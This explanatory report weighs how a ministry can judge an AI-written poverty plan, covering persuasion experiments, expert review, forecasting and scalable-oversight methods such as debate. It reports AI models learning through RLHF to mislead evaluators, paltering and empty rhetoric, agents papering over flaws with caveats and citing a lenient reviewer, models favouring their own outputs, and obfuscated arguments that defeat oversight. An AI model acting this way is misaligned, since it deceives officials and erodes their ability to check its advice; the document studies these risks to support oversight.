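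*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that their setup is realistic because people with limited time can't check long sources either. The critics have the better case about how a careful developer would train a model, but the researchers' point applies quite well to a busy minister. A minister who reads a plan without opening its sources is judging it without the source text, as the reward model did when it was not given the story.

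Advice can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) is about what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, statements made without regard for whether they are true. It sorts these statements into four categories, and its benchmark has 2,400 scenarios spanning 100 AI assistants. The examples here are invented.

| Category | What it could look like in a plan to end poverty |
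| --- | --- |
| Empty rhetoric | "This bold programme opens a new era of shared prosperity." |
| Weasel words | "Many experts suggest that grants can often help." |
| Paltering, or misleading with true statements | "Poverty fell after the pilot began", when it fell just as fast elsewhere |
| Unverified claims | "The grants will pay for themselves within five years." |

RLHF made these problems significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step before answering especially increased empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead), and weasel words were the most common form in political contexts. Fact-checking would catch little of this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, "Poverty fell after the pilot began" would count as accurate if the dates and figures were right, even if the pilot didn't cause the fall. The tests date from mid-2025, so they can't show how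 often current models write this way.

### Persuading people of true things

AI persuasion can also correct people's mistakes. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a ten-question quiz, with bonuses for the most accurate, while a partner tried to influence their answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could also earn a bonus. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

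Some of the wrong answers were made up. One question asked whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language, but no Shiamesh civilisation existed. Other questions asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

Claude was more persuasive than the human partners, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. It increased quiz takers' accuracy and earnings when it argued for right answers, and reduced both when it argued for wrong ones. So persuasion can spread knowledge if the persuader has it and uses it honestly. But the researchers had given Claude the correct answers to the factual questions. Nobody can do that for a question about ending poverty, and the quiz doesn't show that a more persuasive model is more likely to find the correct answer.

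A true argument can also fail to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, although that perception had no bearing on whether the economists were right. A minister who distrusts the company behind a model should therefore be as careful about rejecting its plan on instinct as about accepting it.

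### Reading a fluent plan

Like a milestone that failing plans often meet, a convincing argument is weak evidence if the AI can easily produce one for a false claim too. Suppose the minister gives the plan's main claim a 40% chance of being true before reading. If the AI can write a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones, finding the plan convincing should raise that chance only slightly:

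(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.43

If the AI could write a convincing case for only 20% of false claims, the chance would rise to 73%. These percentages are invented, but the voter study gives a reason to expect something closer to the first case. Petrova reports that when a chatbot argued for legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. When it argued against legalisation, support among people who had favoured it fell considerably. How strongly either group was persuaded is little evidence of whether legalisation was a good idea.

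Reading an AI's plan instead of discussing it with the AI only partly protects people from being persuaded. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies that the message still moved opinions by about 7 points. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that AI-written messages changed attitudes towards policies such as a carbon tax, in experiments with 4,829 people.

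The best-supported way for the ministry to get a plan that is easier to judge is to ask for fewer claims and make each one checkable. It could request the five claims that matter most to the recommendation, each with its source and the supporting passage. Readers rarely notice false claims unaided, so an official has to check each claim against its source. At an hour each, five claims take most of a day and 37 take a working week.

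The shorter plan will probably seem less impressive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length of the AI's messages, participants rated its arguments almost 12 points weaker and felt they had learned less by a similar margin. The evidence for short plans is indirect, because the experiment measured how much people's opinions changed, not whether shorter messages left them with more accurate beliefs.

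Stated probabilities let officials score the adviser later, but they may be less useful to someone reading the plan today. None of these experiments tested whether they improve a reader's judgement. A moderate tone cannot replace stated probabilities. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but were more persuasive.

The ministry should also ask for counterarguments. In a separate conversation, it could have the same system write the best case for fertiliser subsidies and against cash grants, at the same length and with the same number of claims. If the minister finds both documents convincing, that reaction is not much of a guide to their accuracy. This advice rests mainly on evidence that AI can persuade people in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity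 to think of objections. Both documents could repeat the same false figure, so an official still has to check the claims.

Waiting before deciding only partly protects against persuasion. In the 2025 study, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion a month after talking with GPT-4o. After five to ten months in the 2026 study, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but few ministers can delay a budget that long.

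## What does independent expert review catch, and what does it miss?

The ministry could also send the plan to outside experts. It would have to tell them what to look for, because finding errors in a plan, predicting what it will achieve and judging whether it suits the country are different skills, and experts are much better at some than others.

### Finding errors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts review papers written by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for the conference.

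The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same question, called this "a huge leap". Checking the references or rerunning the code would not have revealed the problem, because the agents supplied code to reproduce their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

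The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show how often such experts would reject good work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one experiment was repeated with it, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Ordinary reviewers are less reliable than people who have worked on the exact question. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review some of the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The conference also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. So one favourable review of the ministry's plan would be weak evidence that the plan has no serious errors. A reviewer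 who has run a cash transfer programme in a similar country would be more likely to find such errors, but would need days.

### Predicting results

People who can find errors in a trial's design may be no better than others at predicting its result. The best evidence on this comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and collect forecasts of its results before releasing them. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for the site's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results.

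Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's own field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so the ministry should be wary of letting the most confident specialist on a panel settle an argument about numbers.

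Forecasters made a larger error when predicting the results of a trial of AI assistance in the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic molecular biology tasks, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters in advance what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

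| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, the true rate with language models could plausibly have been as high as 13%, but even the superforecasters' median forecast was above that. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The gap between the superforecasters and the two groups of subject experts could be due to chance (p = 0.24 for the group with language models), so this study alone doesn't show that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. The result is consistent with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that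 field expertise doesn't help.

Experts can be too pessimistic as well. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, nearly all the collaborators they surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents completed all the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers had to fix.

Forecasts of change in a whole society may be harder still. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes tournaments in which 86 teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, then forecast the following year month by month. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical methods such as using the historical average, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The ministry should compare any expert forecast of next year's poverty level with a simple continuation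 of the trend.

### Ideas on paper and in practice

Reviewers usually have to judge a plan before anyone has tried it, and two studies by Si and colleagues suggest that this can favour AI. In one, experts compared research ideas from people and from a language model without knowing the source of each. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel, though other research describes such ideas as often less feasible than human proposals.

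In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the AI. Reviewers then rated the finished research on the same measures as before. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in rating on a ten-point scale.

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
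| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas above the human ideas on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After the researchers carried out the ideas, the AI's scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. That final difference could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, but it does show that the AI's initial lead was misleading.

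One reason is that reviewers of an idea have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of finished research can look at the results. Selection may also have contributed, because the AI system started with 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. An idea chosen this way, before anyone has tested it, is more likely than most to look better than it is. The same could happen if an AI company drafted 50 versions of a poverty plan and sent the ministry the one its software rated highest.

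These were computer science research ideas that a researcher can try out in weeks or months, so the evidence applies to a national poverty plan only by analogy.

### Judging local fit

Experts who know a country may see obstacles that a plan leaves out. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, tested this with ten papers from a Chinese social security journal. They removed each paper's policy recommendations and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the rest of the text. Three experts then ranked the two AI versions and the original without knowing the source of each.

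The experts ranked DeepSeek's advice first for nine of the ten papers and the human researchers' advice first for the other. They ranked GPT-4o's advice last for nine. But their comments were less favourable to DeepSeek than their rankings. They praised its advice for numerical targets and coordination between government departments, but criticised it more than the human researchers' advice for high costs, likely resistance and poor control of risks.

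One of DeepSeek's plans, on social insurance for delivery riders, included fines of two to three times any unpaid contributions, self-service terminals at delivery stations, and a three-phase timetable. According to the plan's own feasibility assessment, the costs were controllable and resistance would be low. If the ministry asked its reviewers only which plan was best, it could end up with one that they ranked first but doubted anyone could carry out.

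GPT-4o recommended more professional carers for disabled elderly people in China, but Ke and colleagues point out that the country was already about three million short. A local expert would notice the shortage immediately, but a foreign economist checking the plan's sources might miss it.

The study is small, and nobody put any of the recommendations into practice. DeepSeek-R1 condensed the human researchers' paragraphs into bullet points to match the AI versions. Other people checked that the meaning was the same, but the bullet points may have lost some of the reasoning. One of the three authors works for Baichuan, a Chinese AI company.

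A larger study, *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), used records of real households seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis, Missouri. Two language models compared households in pairs and chose which should get priority for intensive help, and the researchers combined these choices into rankings. To protect people's privacy, the researchers used only small models that could run on their own computers.

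Each model ranked the same households twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings' correlations with the city's official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. A model whose rankings change this much between runs can't be following a stable local rule about who comes first.

The researchers also tested whether the rankings predicted which households had received intensive housing help. For single adults, the main official score ranked a household that got help above one that didn't 69% of the time. Llama's rankings did so 62% of the time and DeepSeek's 51% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than guessing.

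A poor match with these decisions doesn't prove that the models were wrong. Help also depended on which housing was available, and other researchers have criticised the main official score for bias and for oversimplifying people's needs. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes chose less vulnerable households that gained more from intensive help. Whether that is better than helping the most vulnerable households is a value judgement. The small models' rankings may also be a poor guide to how the best current systems would rank the same households.

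### Why agreement doesn't prove that advice is right

Many studies score AI advice by how closely it matches what experts said. The United Nations University study of homelessness, for example, measured how often a model and local experts chose the same policy. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), five specialists rated AI-written recommendations for care homes and child protection, using criteria that included agreement with the original report's recommendation.

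Edwards and colleagues also warn that the process of writing such recommendations can be biased, and that the results are very often of poor quality. A model can therefore lose marks on that criterion for correcting a bad recommendation. The specialists also rated how well each recommendation followed from the evidence. This is a better test, but it still can't show whether the recommendation would work.

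Agreement is most informative when two advisers make their errors independently. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and an expert and an AI each judge plans correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and both call the plan sound, the chance that it is sound rises to 94%:

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If both instead rely on the same studies and always reach the same verdict, the chance is 80%, the same as with one adviser. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, including experts' papers, so the ministry's chance is probably between these figures.

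Experts also make the same errors as one another. All three groups in the laboratory study greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices. Adding another hundred virologists would have made the virologists' median more precise but no closer to 5%. The ministry can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers who have learned from different evidence. An economist may know the trials of cash grants, while a district paymaster knows how often the money arrives late.

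### What makes a reviewer independent?

A reviewer who didn't write the plan can still have an interest in approving it, so the ministry should check four things to make sure the review is independent.

A reviewer's fee and chances of future work shouldn't depend on the verdict, so the company that supplied the plan shouldn't choose or pay the reviewers. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could do both, and could pay the whole fee before the review starts.

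Reviewers also need access to the underlying data. For the transfer plan, that means the household surveys, the payment rule, the cost calculations and the AI's full answers. A reviewer with only a ten-page summary can't tell whether the payment rule misses families who have a solid house but no income.

They must also be free to publish. Otherwise the ministry could commission five reviews and release the best one. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of approving a bad plan, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five approves it is 83%:

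1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Kirgis and colleagues see the same problem in AI research. A developer can easily submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Finally, reviewers should have no stake in whether the government adopts the plan. A payment company charging 2% would earn $2.4 billion a year from a programme that transfers $120 billion. Its engineers may know more than anyone else about delivering payments, so the ministry should ask them for evidence, but not whether to go ahead. A fertiliser supplier has the opposite interest, and a researcher who has spent twenty years promoting a rival programme may struggle to judge this one fairly.

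### Who can advise a poor country?

These conditions are difficult for a low-income country to meet. In his essay on AI and development, Hanney considers who could advise such a government on AI policy. The World Bank may be its lender, AI companies want future revenue, other governments are taking sides between China and the United States, and consultancies often sell expensive systems that their clients don't need. In his example, a minister would do best to wait a few years for cheaper AI models and not borrow for data centres, but none of these advisers has much reason to recommend that.

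The transfer plan has a similar problem. The World Bank might lend money for it, and the promise depends on the Bank's own estimate of extreme poverty in 2035. This is less worrying because the Bank publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. It would still be better for someone outside the Bank to review the loan.

Hanney would like more of this work to come from economists who live in the countries concerned. They are more likely to know which districts have no bank and which officials people trust. But they may not be independent of the government if, for example, it pays their salaries at a state university. Economists from a neighbouring country may be freer to disagree and still know the region well.

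A small government may not find a reviewer who has the necessary knowledge and no conflict of interest. It can then choose reviewers whose interests differ, publish those interests and take note when the reviewers agree. If a lender and an auditor whose job is to limit public debt both think the cost estimate is too low, their interests are unlikely to explain why they agree.

Money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Hanney says very few academics refuse to write for his platform, VoxDev, although it doesn't pay them. But a thorough review takes much longer than a short article, so the ministry can't count on getting several days of unpaid work.

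### Can another AI do the review?

AI reviewers cost little and could check every page, but they may favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than summaries by others, even when people considered them equally good. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. A ministry that uses the same model to write and review its plan could therefore get an overly favourable review.

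In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer that received only the finished document and the conference's review form. In about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewer rejected them for their flaws or would have rejected any paper.

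The AI reviewer was worse at judging which flaws mattered. The human experts considered the hand-picked test examples one of the most serious faults, but the AI reviewer listed them among many minor complaints. The agents then added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. The agents could also use three outside AI review tools. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

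*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. AI review is probably most useful to the ministry as a first search for errors, using a different company's model from the one that wrote the plan. A person should then decide which errors could make the plan fail.

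### A review procedure for the transfer plan

The ministry could divide the review among people with different skills, so that nobody has to approve the whole plan.

| Part of the plan | Who reviews it | What they write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Two researchers who can read the original studies and data | A list of claims that the sources don't support |
| Effects | At least ten forecasters, including some with good records in other fields | The expected fall in poverty, with an 80% range |
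| Delivery | Local officials, payment staff and people who have run similar programmes | The chance that 80% of eligible households receive every payment |
| Values | Members of parliament, poor households and people who would pay or miss out | The choices built into the plan, and which of them they reject |

The reviewers who assess values don't need to agree, and nobody can score them for accuracy. One might object that the 1% target leaves the families who are hardest to reach in poverty, and another that the money should go to clinics. Their task is to make sure ministers know they are making these choices.

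Reviewers of effects and delivery should write down their forecasts before they talk to each other. In the laboratory study, forecasters' estimates of the risk of a future disease outbreak moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions. Some of that shift was probably sensible learning from the results. But when people discuss a plan before any results exist, their forecasts can converge without becoming more accurate.

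The ministry could also post the design of its first pilot on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where a paid panel helps each study get about 50 responses. In its newsletter, the platform recommends combining several people's forecasts, moving the result towards realistic benchmarks, and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

Suppose five reviewers expect the grants to cut poverty by 6, 8, 9, 14 and 18 percentage points, an average of 11. If earlier forecasts for similar trials were typically one and a half times the actual effect, the ministry should expect a cut of about 7 points. That is less than half of the 15 points in the plan, and just below the 8 points needed for the pilot to move to its next stage. Vivalt's 2026 test suggests that adding AI forecasts would be useful, if the ministry records them separately so it can compare them with people's forecasts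 later.

Each reviewer should also name the one problem most likely to make the plan fail. The ministry then has to change the plan, test for that problem in the pilot, or explain in writing why it disagrees. Adding a sentence about "implementation challenges" shouldn't count as a response.

The final report should include dissenting views under the reviewers' names, unless someone could lose a job by signing. Suppose three delivery reviewers give a 75% chance that the payments will arrive and a fourth gives 40%. Reporting only the average, about 66%, would hide the fourth reviewer's warning, and that reviewer may be the only one who has worked in the northern districts.

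The UK government's standard for this kind of work is the *Aqua Book*. The Treasury first published it in 2015, after mistakes in government analysis forced the government to cancel the award of a rail franchise. The *Aqua Book* separates the roles of commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and assuring its quality. It also calls for analysts to make their work repeatable and state its uncertainty. Checks range from a colleague's review to an outside audit, depending on the risk.

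The ministry could use Britain's *Aqua Book* for its cost calculations with few changes. The procedure here is stricter about independence, because the *Aqua Book* allows a reviewer to work for the same department. It also requires scored forecasts and published dissent, which the *Aqua Book* does not. Those additions would be excessive for a minor budget estimate, but they cost little compared with a $120-billion-a-year programme.

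Written forecasts are also useful after the pilot. One researcher who has used the Social Science Prediction Platform says they help when a study finds little or no effect and people claim they never expected one. The ministry can look up what each reviewer predicted and give more weight next time to those who were closest. It should do this cautiously at first, since the most accurate reviewer in a single pilot may have been lucky.

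## Can people check advice from a system that knows more than they do?

Expert reviewers can correct the ministry's plan only if they recognise its mistakes. That becomes harder as AI systems come to know more than their reviewers. Methods known as scalable oversight are meant to let people judge AI work that they couldn't fully check unaided, but researchers disagree about how well these methods can work.

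Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks that evaluating work is usually much easier than producing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He bases this on practical experience and doesn't argue it in detail. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

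Christiano was replying to *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI searches through options that people never consider, and that its plans take effect in a world nobody fully understands. He concludes that people can't tell by inspecting a plan whether its consequences will be good. He compares this to showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who couldn't work out why the air comes out cold because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

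John Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his refrigerator or chair, he would expect to find faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed them in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He thinks people who delegate difficult research to AI will have the same problem.

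Wentworth gives no measurements and accepts that his claim would be very costly to test. One reader replied that researching popular products had mostly revealed good features they hadn't noticed. Another pointed out, usefully for the ministry, that a reviewer who can't tell whether a piece of work is right can reject it or ask for an explanation, and that the greater danger is a reviewer who feels sure but has overlooked something.

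### A proof and a twenty-year plan

Suppose an AI system produces a thousand-page proof of a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. If the proof is written in a formal language, ordinary software can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter how capable the system that found it is. People still have to make sure that the formal theorem means what they intended, but they can do that without understanding the proof.

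Suppose the system gives the ministry a plan that runs until 2046. It would pay cash grants until 2032, then move the money into irrigation and secondary schools. Officials can check the plan's sources, its arithmetic and today's prices, but not whether the wells will still have water in 2040 or whether there will be jobs for school leavers. Nobody can observe the outcome for twenty years, and even then they won't know what would have happened without the plan.

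Failure may not be very informative either. A comment on Wentworth's essay gives the example of 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product. The product works only if every part does, and the company can launch it only once. If it fails, a worker may never find out whether their part caused the failure. The ministry could be in the same position in 2046.

Christiano's view fits the proof much better than the plan. He recognises the problem with the plan in a footnote to his post, which lists bad actions that have no consequences people could recognise for many years. The two sides disagree more about whether other AI systems can help people find such problems in time.

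In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike explains that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out. If flaws in a development plan are also easier to confirm than to find, an AI critic could help officials check a plan they couldn't check alone.

### How debate works

Christiano also co-wrote the best-known proposal for using AI critics this way. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a contest with five steps:

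1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each one gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they can point out errors in each other's arguments.
4. A judge who knows less than either system decides which one gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the original proposal, both systems may give the same answer. Most experiments instead assign them opposite answers.

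Suppose the ministry asks how to pay grants in its northern districts. One system recommends mobile phone payments. The other objects that most poor households there have no phone. The first replies that village agents could collect the money for them, and the second cites a pilot in which agents kept a tenth of each payment. The official knew none of this but can check the pilot's report. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the official reads four statements instead of a 400-page comparison of payment methods.

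Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. It also needs well-matched debaters, because a much stronger system might lie in ways that its opponent can't refute.

Debaters can sometimes narrow a large question to a small one. Suppose a system claims that a programme in 300 districts will cost $2.4 billion, and its opponent says this is too low. The first system must then give separate costs for two halves of the country. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, so the opponent picks that half and the first system divides it again. After at most nine divisions, they are arguing about one district, whose records an official can check. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below a very large number.

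The method can fail for forecasts that depend on chance. Suppose each year has a one-in-three chance of a good harvest, and a system describes a future with good harvests in all twenty years. An official who checks any single year will find nothing implausible, although the chance of twenty in a row is about one in 3.5 billion. The opponent could win in this case by counting the good harvests, but Irving and colleagues don't expect every misleading simulation to have such an obvious sign, and they left the problem unsolved.

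They also point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The poverty rate in 2046 is similarly hidden today. For such questions, they suggest that judges reward a system that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. If judges accept claims of ignorance too easily, though, every debate could end with the conclusion that nobody can know anything.

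### What the experiments found

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters had the full story. Each judge chose between two answers after three rounds of argument, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

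*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 on which people already had strong opinions. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. GPT-4o supplied the arguments and had access to relevant sources.

In a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and recruited 507 people for the experiments with human judges. They asked about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

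The table gives the share of correct judgements without help, followed by the share with help.

| Study and judges | One AI adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser every time, but it helped much more when the debaters could quote a text containing the answer. With debate, human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did almost as well as people in earlier research who could read the whole story. Debaters arguing about the effects of a plan in 2046 would have no such text to quote.

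About half of the judges' improvement in Carro and colleagues' study only brought them up to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two answers. They still ended with the wrong answer more than 40% of the time. The judges also did better on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but that gain could easily be due to luck.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that relying on one chatbot is risky. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges who had begun with the right one kept it only 49% of the time. With a single adviser, the judges' confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. With debate, the score was 0.231. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, but only about 5 points for sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

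Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

AI judges are less dependable. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A ministry that has one model judge a debate between two others can't assume the verdict will be better than the judge's first guess.

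### When does AI criticism help?

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem and a critic say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with giving the judge only the solution and the first model's defence of it.

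The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic and Opus 4.5 as the judge. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solutions far less often once it had a critic's opinion to read, and tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. A busy official could easily do the same with a list of AI-written objections, some of which may be invented.

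These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five combinations are too few to establish a general law. Software could also test every solution in the experiment, which nobody can do with a poverty plan. Elasky and colleagues cite other research in which debate and three similar methods all worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

### Flaws that neither side can find

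A more serious problem for debate is that a system can build an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, illustrates this with prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves.

Suppose a system wrongly claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It sorts the possible divisors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. At least one of those 100 claims must be false. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its divisors, so the system's opponent knows that the argument is wrong. But to identify a false claim, the opponent would have to find a divisor, and for a number this long that could be practically impossible. The first system may not know where the flaw is either.

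A development plan can have the same form. Suppose the plan to 2046 rests on 300 small estimates, such as the price of maize in one district and the share of girls who will finish school in another. Together they imply that incomes will grow faster than in any comparable country, so a critic has good reason to think something is wrong. Yet each estimate looks reasonable and has a source. If checking one takes a week, one person would need almost six years to check them all. The official has to weigh 300 specific claims against the critic's vague objection, and may well prefer the claims.

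An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), addressed a related imbalance with debates designed so that the side with the right answer can expect a larger reward even if it has limited computing power. But debaters could still obfuscate an argument even when it was broken into parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the opponent estimate the probability that each part is true, so it doesn't have to name the false one. The first system, called the prover, can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. If the prover can't tell which part is false either, it has no reliable way to choose which estimate to challenge.

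For the plan, the opponent might give each of the 300 estimates a 99% chance of being right. If the plan needs all of them and their errors are independent, its chance of success is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The official learns that the plan will probably fail, although nobody has found the flaw.

The mathematical guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the overall answer much. This plan isn't stable. If the opponent gave each estimate 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance of success would rise from 5% to 74%, and no official could tell which percentage was right. A total cost is much more stable. If 300 districts cost about the same and one estimate is wrong by 10%, the total changes by only 0.03%. The ministry should therefore prefer plans that can survive a few wrong estimates, partly because it has a better chance of checking them.

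### When several models agree

Agreement between models, like agreement between an expert and an AI, is the strongest evidence when their errors are independent. If five models each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time.

But the models have learned from much of the same text. Suppose that on 15% of questions, all five have picked up the same mistake from it. On the rest, each is right 94% of the time and their errors are independent, so each model is still right about 80% of the time overall. They now agree on the right answer in 63% of cases and on the wrong one in 15%, so the chance that a unanimous answer is right is:

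0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15) ≈ 0.81

Four extra opinions have raised the ministry's confidence by only one percentage point. The 15% is invented, but it is easy to imagine models sharing a mistake. Five models whose training data ended before June 2025 could all give the World Bank's old poverty line of $2.15 a day.

In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 46% to 65%. None of the group methods significantly improved AI judges' accuracy, even with larger panels. Shared errors among the AI judges could explain this, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate them.

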